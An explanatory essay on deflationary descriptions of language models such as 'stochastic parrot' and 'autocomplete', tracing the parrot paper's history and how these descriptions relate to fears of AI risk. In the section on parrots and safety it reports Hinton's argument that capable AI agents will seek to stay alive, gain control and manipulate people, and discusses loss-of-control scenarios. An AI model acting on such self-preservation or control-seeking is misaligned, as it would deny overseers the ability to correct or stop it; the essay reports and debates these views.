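# Deflationary descriptions of language models and the perception of AI risk

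## What do the deflationary descriptions claim?

People describe a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude either as a program that predicts the next piece of text or as an assistant that pursues a task for its user. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) thinks the first description is badly incomplete. If it were complete, she writes in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, readers would have grounds to dismiss both Silicon Valley's promises and the warnings that AI systems might act on their own against human interests. If a chatbot does pursue tasks, it matters how well it pursues them and what happens when it pursues the wrong one.

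Descriptions such as "text predictor" are *deflationary*, meaning that they imply a language model is less than it seems. Other familiar examples are "autocomplete", "just statistics" and "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) adds "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" and "the average of the internet". Lin grants that each phrase captures something real. Several began as analogies with a limited purpose and became misleading when people used them as general accounts of what the systems are. The accuracy of "just autocomplete" depends on what the prediction involves.

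### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The function takes in text divided into *tokens*. Many tokens are whole words, and others are word fragments or punctuation marks. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which becomes seven tokens because the software splits the uncommon name into "Lei" and "den".

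The function outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The example below uses the text "The kettle is on the" and invented probabilities, as if only four tokens could follow.

| Next token | Probability (invented) | Loss if the real text continues this way | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| table | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| counter | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
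| floor | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

To write a sentence, a program picks one token from this list, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The rule for picking is separate from the model. A "greedy" rule always picks "stove". *Sampling* draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "stove" about six times in ten and "floor" about once in twenty. Many products adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The last column shows the new probabilities, which favor the likeliest tokens more strongly. Lin objects to "the average of the internet" because the model holds a whole distribution of possible continuations. Bland prose usually reflects choices by the product's makers, such as a low temperature or later training that favors generic phrasing.

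Training uses text that already exists, so the true next token is known. The *loss* for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it (natural logarithms, in the table). If the real sentence continues with "stove", the loss is 0.51; if it continues with "floor", the loss is 3.00, a heavy penalty for having thought the truth unlikely. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. Should "stove" rise from 0.60 to 0.80, its loss falls to 0.22. For a passage, the losses add up:

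loss = − Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the same formula, summed over every text in the training data. Some textbooks omit the minus sign and describe maximizing the result, which is equivalent.

Adding up the losses for each token gives the same result as scoring the whole text at once, which the word "autocomplete" tends to hide. Suppose the kettle sentence ends after "stove", and the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.50. The losses for "stove" and the full stop are 0.51 and 0.69, which add up to 1.20. The probability of the pair is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the negative logarithm of 0.30 is also 1.20. To get a low loss on a detective novel, a model has to give good odds to the murderer's name on the last page, and anything that helps it predict that name, even from many chapters earlier, helps lower the loss.

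### Five claims in one phrase

Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) complains that people call models next-token predictors and conclude that they cannot do some task, have no real cognition, or are only guessing. Each of these conclusions needs its own argument. Calling a model "just autocomplete" can mean at least five different claims, about how people trained it, how it computes its answers, whether it understands anything, whether it has goals, and how much it can do.

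The claim about **training** is true of the first and longest stage, which is the only stage for some models. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into one of these, the base version of GPT-2. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence with an invented politician, "the first president ever to resign under fire". The makers of commercial chatbots train the model further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Piper concludes that today's chatbots are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied under the article that all such models are next-token predictors at every stage, since the later training only shifts the probabilities.

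Much of that quarrel is about two meanings of one term. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, insist on separating them: training a model to predict the next token of existing text, and generating new text one token at a time. The reader is right that a chatbot still generates that way after reward training. Piper is right that matching existing text is no longer the only thing that shaped it. (The reader also holds that nearly all the information in a chatbot comes from the base stage, which is a further claim and a harder one to check.)

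How a model computes its predictions is a separate question, because the loss rewards good probabilities however the network arrives at them. The most literal version of "just statistics" is a table of counts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the phrase "The best pet is a". The program counts how often "dog" and how often "cat" came next in its training text, then turns the counts into probabilities. Such programs, called n-gram models, existed long before chatbots. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of five tokens, while a modern training collection holds on the order of 10¹³ tokens. Nearly every row of the table would be empty, and a plain table assigns zero probability to any sequence that didn't appear in the training text.

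So a large model must do something other than look up long sequences, but what it does need not be impressive. A more careful deflationist says that the network relies on many shallow rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models memorize fragments and use word-sequence statistics, but they argue that the same models also contain more sophisticated mechanisms, and that knowing the training task does little to show which mechanism handles a given question. Scott Alexander makes this last point with an analogy to evolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum.

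Whether a model **understands** is harder to settle because, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the word has no agreed definition. One proposal it covers, from Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, ties understanding to causal knowledge about concepts, which models may or may not gain by learning from correlations. Lin separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experienced kind that people have. Lin can therefore credit models with a good deal of functional understanding and none of the human kind, partly agreeing with both sides of the debate. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls these sides inflationists, who hold that at least some descriptions of models in mental terms are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists, who deny it. Few writers are deflationist about everything, however. Bender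 and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument, for instance, concerns whether models grasp the meaning of language, and someone could accept it while leaving open whether a model plans.

**Goals** and understanding can each exist without the other. A chess program selects moves that lead to checkmate, and adjusts its play to get there when the opponent interferes, without understanding any language. One can also imagine a system that explains a contract perfectly but has no goals. Lin would reserve words such as "desire" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, but also notes that a model running in a loop with tools can serve as a decision-making controller while every step remains next-token prediction. Such a system is an AI agent, and "it only predicts tokens" is true of each step but leaves open what the steps accomplish together.

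The last claim, about **ability**, is the easiest to test against evidence. In one case that Lin cites, a language model called Codex, once connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Measuring this did not require settling whether Codex understood genes. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a model that minimizes the next-token loss produces passages that a statistical test cannot tell from its training text, because any test that could tell them apart could be used to reduce the loss further. Nagarajan and Bachmann give critics a better argument than the slogan by showing that, in certain classes of task, training on next tokens can fail to produce an accurate predictor. The two results are compatible, because the theorem applies when training has reached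 a low loss, and Nagarajan and Bachmann describe cases where it does not.

A person can therefore correctly call a chatbot a next-token predictor and still be wrong about what it will do when given a task.

### Which risk?

"Worry about AI" also needs to be broken down, because it covers largely unrelated harms. Present harms come from AI already in use: biased decisions, false information, labor abuses, and people relying on answers they should have checked. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do damage, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Job loss can happen without malice or malfunction. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them.

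Official classifications divide AI risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three headings: malicious use; malfunctions, which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability; and systemic risks, which include effects on the labor market. It leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A questionnaire based on this list would miss much of what worried the critics who called language models "stochastic parrots".

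The five claims matter more for some of these risks than for others. A swindler who wants ten thousand persuasive letters needs a model that writes well, whether or not it has goals. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator cares about ability and price. Loss of control depends on both ability and something that works like a goal. One description could therefore raise some fears and lower others. A person who hears that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" may worry more about made-up medical advice, since autocomplete does not check facts, and less about machines that resist being switched off. Or the phrase may lower every worry by making the technology sound trivial. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect occurs, but Lin leans towards the second and thinks that calling models mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

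There is some evidence that people's answers do separate along these lines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, separated concern about existential catastrophe from concern about immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Because the experiments grouped job losses with bias and misinformation as immediate harms, the result does not show that concerns about these also separate from each other. A study that reports a single score for "AI risk" could miss even the difference between concern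 about catastrophe and concern about immediate harms.

### Experiments, correlations and the size of an effect

Suppose a survey finds that people who call chatbots autocomplete worry less about losing control of AI. The phrase may have calmed them, people who were already calm may like the phrase, or something else may have produced both. Daily work is one candidate. Piper's impression is that how seriously people take AI depends above all on whether their work has led them to use it, and such work could easily change both their vocabulary and their fears. Statisticians can adjust only for the alternatives they think of and measure.

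A *framing experiment* deals with this by assigning descriptions at random. In Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, some participants read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Random assignment should balance prior opinions and occupations across the groups, so a difference in later answers that is too large to be luck must come from the text. The researchers asked separately about responsibility for harms, loss of control, replacement of workers, safety testing and the overall effect on society. They also gave one group articles warning of catastrophe, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without that check, a finding of "no effect" might only mean that the method was too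 weak to produce one. Such experiments cannot reproduce the effect of years of headlines, because participants read only seven or eight pages in one sitting. Surveys have the advantage here, since their respondents have lived through those years.

Two numbers recur in this research. The *effect size d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If one group averages 3.4 on a worry scale, the other averages 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1.0 (invented figures again), d is 0.2. By convention, that is a small effect. A person drawn at random from the more worried group would outscore one from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The 0.28 in Hoes and Gilardi's first study is a difference in scale points, which must be divided by the standard deviation to give d. A *correlation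 coefficient*, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line pattern) to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 between seeing a mind in AI and fearing it would account for 9 percent of the variation in fear.

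## Where did the descriptions come from and how did they spread?

"Stochastic parrot" has the best-documented origin of the familiar deflationary descriptions. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, who worked on language at the University of Washington, coined it with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led a Google team on the ethics of AI. Their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was about how big language models had become. BERT, a well-known model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. The paper expressed doubt that anyone had weighed the downsides of building ever larger models.

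### What the paper argued

The parrot turns up about halfway through, in an argument about how people read. Speakers share common ground, mean to get something across, and keep track of what the other person knows. Readers do much the same with an absent author, building up a partial picture of whoever wrote the words. A language model's training data contain only the words, Bender and colleagues argue, so its text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader. The coherence people find in it comes from their own habits of interpretation. The model itself is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". (Bender and Alexander Koller had made the case about meaning the year before, with a thought experiment about an octopus.)

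In *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview that Bender, Costello and colleagues published in 2025, Bender said the phrase includes "stochastic" to answer the objection that parrots repeat, whereas chatbots compose new sentences. She explained that the system draws words at random according to a probability distribution, so it parrots its sources without quoting them.

Of the five claims that people can make with "just autocomplete", the parrot definition covers computation (the model stitches text together by probability), understanding (it has none) and something close to goals (it has no intention to communicate). "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is more guarded about ability. It grants that GPT-3 wrote text that seemed coherent over whole paragraphs and that large models had "bulldozed" existing tests of language understanding. It argues that the models succeeded only where manipulating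 linguistic form was enough, but gives no way to tell in advance which tasks those are. A reader in 2021 could therefore accept the definition without knowing whether language models would one day write working software.

Most of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about harms, beginning with those to the environment. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that developing one translation model, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. Training BERT once, without such tuning, took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues were equally interested in who would be harmed. They gave the example of people in the Maldives, who risked losing their islands to rising seas while nobody was building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

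"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about the text used to train language models. Even a huge collection of web pages can underrepresent some groups. OpenAI had gathered the data for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and 67 percent of Reddit's American users in a 2016 survey were men. The makers of another collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. The paper predicted that this would remove many pages written by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography. The collections had also grown too large to document afterwards, so nobody could trace a model's prejudices to their source. The paper proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as the budget covers.

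"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that researchers in the field were wasting their time. About 26 percent of the papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of this research tried to beat tests of understanding with systems that, according to the paper, understood nothing.

The paper next describes harms that arise when people take a model's output for somebody's words. A model can repeat stereotypes and abuse to readers who belong to the targeted group, or to readers who then act on them. Extremists could use one to fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathizers. In one real case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. A model can also leak personal information, which does not depend on anyone being fooled.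 An attacker can extract names and addresses that the model has memorized, and larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

Many of these cases concern accountability. A person who writes something false can be asked to answer for it. Some developers steer a model's output towards a chosen style or topic, but Bender and colleagues deny that this amounts to communicative intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

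"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not list loss of control among the harms, and its argument does not require a model to have aims of its own. The harm occurs when people believe, spread or act on text that nobody takes responsibility for. Taking "it's only a parrot" as reassurance therefore reverses the paper's argument. The authors presented the models' lack of understanding as a reason for alarm, and they ended by calling work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development".

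### The dispute at Google

The paper was in the news three months before the conference that published it. After it was submitted, Google asked Gebru either to withdraw it or to remove its employees' names. She refused without further discussion of the request, and told a vice president that she would plan her departure if Google could not explain itself. On December 2, 2020, she received an email "accepting her resignation". Gebru and her co-authors say she was fired. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said publicly that the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

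Mitchell lost her job at Google in February 2021. The published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". Bender's slides for a 2022 talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, also credit Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators, though the paper does not list them as authors.

Press coverage of the paper focused on Google at first. Bender keeps a selection of this coverage on a page called *Stochastic Parrots*, with 34 items from December 2020 to January 2024. Twenty-two of them date from before 2022, and eight of those have Google or Gebru in the headline. Only three of the 34 headlines mention a parrot, one in Spanish from September 2021 and two in English from November 2023 and January 2024. This is rough evidence because the list is hand-picked, but it suggests that the firings made the paper famous and that the phrase became famous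 later, after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022.

Bender told Costello and the other interviewers that when she and her co-authors were writing the paper in late 2020, they thought they were on "thin ice" with the parrot section, because hardly anyone used language models to write. The models were mostly components of other systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one component turns sound into several candidate sentences, and the language model ranks them by how closely they resemble its training text. The meaning comes from the speaker. The paper's hypothetical reader takes synthetic text for a person's considered words. Two years later, millions of people were putting questions directly to a language model, and such readers had become common.

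### Autocomplete, the blurry JPEG and other relatives

"Just statistics" is the oldest of these descriptions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed language models in the late 1940s, and engineers had some working by the early 1980s. These models were tables of word counts, so "statistics" was a fair description of them. Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of search technology, complained that researchers who used such models without a theory of their task were treating them as "just some convenient technology". Bender and colleagues quoted her in 2021 and think her point still holds for neural networks, although she was writing mainly about the tables. The description has stayed in use even though neural networks have replaced the tables. In February 2026 the Spanish newspaper El País ran an interview with Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna under a headline saying that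 readers of AI text imagine a mind behind it, "but there are only numbers".

"Autocomplete on steroids" and "spicy autocomplete" don't seem to come from any single text. Both were in use by 2023, and both compare a chatbot to the word suggestions on a phone keyboard. "On steroids" implies that the technology has become powerful, while "spicy" is used to mock anyone impressed by it.

The phrase "blurry JPEG of the web" comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who used it in the title of a New Yorker essay about ChatGPT in February 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a photograph, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with plausible guesses. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does something similar with the text of the web, which would explain why its fabrications look so much like its facts. The comparison is quite informative about what a model retains from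 its training, but it does little to explain what happens when someone connects the model to a tool and gives it a job.

By October 2024, when she spoke to Costello and colleagues, Bender had moved on from "parrot" and was calling chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". She had come to regret that "parrot" is also a noun. She and her co-authors had meant the verb, to repeat without understanding, and real parrots, she said, "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". Unlike most critics of the phrase, who find it too deflationary, Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers, worried that calling a program a parrot might lead people to credit it with a parrot's awareness of the world.

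### Measuring the spread

Scholars have cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) thousands of times. Costello and colleagues put the count at over 8,000 in 2025, while an undated listing on the site Mewayz has 4,893. Databases cover different journals, and the lower figure may be older. Citations are poor evidence that scholars have adopted the phrase, because an author may cite the paper for its carbon figures or the demographics of Reddit, or to argue against comparing language models to parrots.

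The American Dialect Society added a special category for AI terms to its vote on the words of 2023. Ben Zimmer, who chaired its committee on new words, told the language museum Planet Word, in *Words & Language*, that talk about programs such as ChatGPT had dominated the year. "Stochastic parrot" won the category, ahead of "ChatGPT", with 106 votes in the first round and 147 in the run-off, according to *American Dialect Society kürt „enshittification“ zum Wort des Jahres 2023*, a German report that reprints the results. It did much worse in the main contest, with 37 votes and then 52, according to the society's *2023 word of the year press release*. The voters are an unusual sample because they care about words. *ADS 2023 Word of the Year (WOTY)*, a commentary on the site Wordorigins, complains about a different nominee that these contests favor words found mainly in academic circles. The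 same could be true of "stochastic parrot", since "stochastic" comes from probability theory.

The evidence that these descriptions spread outside universities is anecdotal. According to the introduction to the Costello interview, Bill Gates has mentioned "stochastic parrot", Sam Altman of OpenAI has posted it, newspapers from the Wall Street Journal to the Thailand News have put it in headlines, and companies have named themselves or their products after it. There seems to be no good count of how often ordinary people use any of these descriptions. To make one, someone would have to search a large collection of text with known dates for each phrase, then separate people who use "stochastic parrot" from those who quote it to mock it. "Autocomplete" would be harder to count, since people mostly use the word to talk about their phones.

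### From language models to "AI"

The 2021 definition covers only language models, but later versions often apply the parrot description to other things. Bender's *Media* page, which lists her press appearances, includes several examples. The Wall Street Journal headline comes from a column by Zimmer, and Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* reproduces part of that column.

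| Date | Where | Wording (translated where necessary) | What is the parrot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Bender and colleagues | "an LM is a system for haphazardly stitching together…" | A language model |
| March 2023 | La Repubblica, headline | "ChatGPT? It's only a parrot" | One chatbot |
| January 2024 | American Dialect Society | "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text" | A language model |
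| January 2024 | Wall Street Journal, headline | "A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent" | AI |
| October 2024 | Le Monde, headline | "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding" | Chatbots |
| July 2025 | RTS (Swiss radio), headline | "AI is a stochastic parrot without the faculty of reasoning" | AI |

The older sense survived, and headline writers have to be brief, but the change matters because the newer sense covers more than language models. Wordorigins explained the winning term as a name for "a generative AI", which would include programs that make pictures. "AI" also covers software that recognizes faces or plays chess, and no theory about word forms and meaning applies to a chess program. Bender would also object to the last headline's use of "AI" at all, because in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the history of the term, Bender (2026) denies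 that it picks out any coherent set of technologies.

The description also lost content as it spread. The dialect society's definition keeps the claim that the model writes plausible text "without having any understanding", but leaves out the reasons for it, which are that the model stitches text together according to probabilities and without intention. The dangers listed in 2021 dropped out too. Costello and colleagues describe "stochastic parrot" as shorthand for problems with the accuracy of language models, but factual error is a small part of the 2021 list, which gives more attention to stereotypes, carbon emissions and undocumented data.

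People also began to apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to one another. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender took this as belittling human beings to make bigger claims for his product. In her account, people with a strong personal stake in AI heard the phrase as an insult to something they identified with, then began using it as an insult against people. She considers it a plain description of a language model but dehumanizing when applied to a person.

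### The authors' corrections of 2026

In 2026, Mitchell and Bender, who both co-wrote the 2021 paper, tried to restore the phrase's original meaning. Mitchell published an essay in March titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". The 2021 text supports her, since it applies the phrase only to the language model and discusses larger systems built around one separately. Bender (2026) followed in May with *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She had been watching the phrase on social media since the paper came out, at first out of a linguist's curiosity, because it is rare to see a coinage develop from the beginning. In June she went over the history again with Gwendolyn Rak of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

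Some readers of the May essay took her to mean that the phrase is a label for how the models function and was never an empirical hypothesis. One of them asked what purpose the label served, and said it implies many claims whether or not its authors intended them. The objection has some merit. "No model of the world" sounds like a claim researchers could test by looking inside a network, and "haphazardly" is hardly neutral.

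Much of the trouble comes from the word "just", which the 2021 definition does not contain. The definition describes a mechanism, in which a language model combines word forms according to probabilities, and "just" adds the claim that nothing else about the model is worth knowing. La Repubblica added the word in a March 2023 headline, as *soltanto*. Newspapers are not solely to blame, since Bender herself, talking to Costello and colleagues in 2024, described a chatbot's output as "actually just haphazardly stitching words together". The original definition's phrase "without any reference to meaning" also already implies some of what "just" adds.

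Even a friendly reader finds it difficult to tell how much the original passage commits its authors to. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through it sentence by sentence in October 2026 and said he was increasingly unsure what was true about the paper's claims "compared to what people claim about its claims". Salvaggio (2026) takes a stochastic parrot to be a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, and he allows that this may not be quite what the authors meant.

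Salvaggio's most useful observation is a grammatical one, that the sentence about intent, the world and the reader describes *text* and what that text is grounded in. It does not directly describe the model, let alone the software around it. He is therefore willing to grant a model some picture of a world, but a closed one made of patterns in how people write. Connecting a chatbot to live train times changes little for him, because the train's position still reaches the model as text. This example is weaker than it looks, because a passenger reading the departures board also learns about the train from text. Salvaggio needs some further difference between the passenger and the chatbot.

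Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind. Companies use people's ratings of answers to adjust their models to please an imagined reader, and he thinks this plainly shows in the text. He does defend the paper's claim that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", which is false on its face, since much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He argues, with the comparison "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic", that the data preserve people's wording but not the intention behind it.

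Salvaggio had already conceded more about AI agents. In *on flocks*, an earlier post on Cybernetic Forests, he recalled having said that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing agentic systems. He prefers to call them "stochastic flocks". When a vice president at Anthropic published a diagram of how agents work together in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, Salvaggio called it a vindication.

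## Do those who call models parrots think AI is safe?

Mostly they do not. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) together, think that AI products already do serious damage, and that warnings about machines escaping human control are nonsense. Others doubt that language models understand anything and still expect them to be dangerous. Some people credit the models with understanding and see little risk of catastrophe. Well-known thinkers hold all four combinations of views:

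| | Takes loss of control seriously | Sees little risk of it |
|---|---|---|
| Credits models with understanding | Geoffrey Hinton | Blaise Agüera y Arcas; Dean Ball (a loose fit) |
| Doubts or denies that they understand | Gary Marcus (with reservations) | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Yann LeCun |

Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told the television program 60 Minutes in October 2023 that a model has to understand a sentence to predict its next word. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He thinks understanding makes such a system more dangerous because it helps the system manipulate people. He also said at the conference that keeping a much smarter AI submissive would not work, and that developers should try to give it something like a mother's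 instinct to protect her child.

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has a similar view of the models but the opposite view of the danger. In a 2021 essay he argued that statistics do amount to understanding, in any testable sense. Two years later he co-wrote an article in the magazine Noema that called AI's existential risk an illusion. Bender still objects to the 2021 essay. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Bender (2026) criticized it for likening language models to Deafblind people, a comparison she considers demeaning to Deafblind people.

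Ball wrote AI policy at the White House until 2025. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he takes AI's abilities seriously enough to want governments to use it to deliver public services, but does not believe it poses a strong risk to civilization. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told the same magazine that he believes it does. Both men were talking about what AI can do, and a person can rate its abilities highly without believing that it understands, so Ball fits his cell only loosely.

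Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, places him among those who think that reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols. In March 2023 he wrote that his near-term worry was "mediocre" AI, meaning unreliable systems that are widely used and have growing access to the outside world. That month he also signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and it becomes a loss of control when an unreliable system acts where nobody can correct or stop it.

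### From "only a parrot" to "it cannot get out of control"

In the simplest version of this argument, a parrot has no goals, something without goals cannot try to escape, and so there is nothing to contain. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates at least seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One of them supplies the first premise, that training minimizes a loss but the finished model pursues nothing when it runs. The essay replies that reasoning models now work through visible intermediate goals. A critic can answer that these are not genuine goals, but then has to say what would count as evidence of genuine goals.

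In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips from a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a week earlier. Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes". One of his guests, the AI researcher David Krueger, said the fear of losing control is about the autonomous agents companies are building and has little to do with chatbots. Bender answered that an agent is just a text-extruding machine somebody has connected to other programs, which lets it take "random actions" in the world. Hanna added that what matters is which connections people made and how much control they gave up.

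They therefore get from calling models parrots to dismissing runaway AI through an argument about responsibility. If the software has no mind, the people who built it, connected it and profited from it are responsible for every decision, and talk of runaway AI excuses them. Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, made the same point about Sanders's comparison with nuclear weapons. She said that nobody discusses a bomb as if it had plans of its own, and that superintelligence, unlike bombs, does not exist. In her writing about the threats from the AI industry, she tries to be clear that "the problem here is people".

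This argument is largely right about blame. A company that connects unreliable software to a payment system should be held responsible for the results. But people can be fully responsible for something they can no longer control, as the owner of a burst dam is responsible for the flood. Bender's description of agents would also worry many engineers. Her word "random" is an exaggeration, since software that acted at random would almost never finish a task. But if she were right, connecting such software to anything important would be reckless.

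Another exchange on the podcast has the same problem. Max Tegmark, a physicist on the panel, had told Sanders to go to the zoo and notice that the smartest species is not in the cages. Hanna doubted that anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale, or that having more of it leads to domination. Bender pointed out that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out". That is a good objection to Tegmark, but it does not support her conclusion that loss of control is imaginary, because people have repeatedly failed to contain viruses even though viruses don't understand or want anything.

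Bender's criticism of Sanders's reasoning is stronger. He began with what many scientists think could happen and within a few sentences described it as a train already under construction. Maréchal then overstated the opposing case by claiming an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against such fears. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, share them, and Hanna's only response was that the two had "gotten lost in the sauce". Bender also rejected a treaty because nuclear treaties bind governments, while private companies build AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample, since it requires governments to police their own chemical industries.

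LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start a company, gives two reasons for not being alarmed about AI. The first is that today's language models, in his view, have no adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan as well as a house cat. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that warnings of an existential threat from AI were "complete B.S." This reason applies only to language models, and LeCun is trying to build something better. His second reason is that future systems can be designed to be safe. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in 2025, LeCun replied that he had long recommended something similar: developers should hardwire an AI so that it can only work towards objectives people give it, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. Whether anyone can build such guardrails for a very capable system is an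 open engineering problem, and the limits of language models have no bearing on it.

Margaret Mitchell, Bender's co-author on the parrot paper, has another reason to distrust the warnings. TIME's 2023 profile, *Margaret Mitchell*, placed her among those who think AI is weaker than many people claim and that predictions of doom help the companies selling it. More recently, according to OODA Loop's *Margaret Mitchell*, she called the idea of artificial general intelligence "just vibes and snake oil". Bender made a similar point on the podcast when she told listeners to look at who funds each side. A financial interest is a good reason to check a warning carefully, but it is weak evidence that the warning is false, because a company can also profit from a true one.

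These views had not softened by October 2026. Bender and Hanna had by then published a reading list in their newsletter for people who wanted to "stay grounded amidst AI doomerism".

### From "only a parrot" to "do not trust it with decisions"

Bender also concludes from the parrot description that the people responsible for a decision should not let a model's output take the place of a judgment, because the output may look like a judgment but no one has made one. She argues for this second conclusion in much more detail than the first, and she put it in the title of her lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024).

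In her encyclopedia article on the term "artificial intelligence", Bender traces this view to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Weizenbaum conceded in 1976 that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, much as they can flip coins. He thought people should not give them such tasks, because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. Since he accepted that computers could do these tasks, a more capable computer would not refute his argument.

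In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that, to prevent corruption, a chatbot named Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts. Bender argues that the government could automate these decisions if they were fully mechanical. She thinks it far more likely that they require judgment, in which case elected officials have handed their duty to something between a lottery and a machine for repeating old biases. She doesn't mention that a chatbot might judge badly and still do better than corrupt officials. She would probably answer that voters can remove a corrupt minister and a court can jail one.

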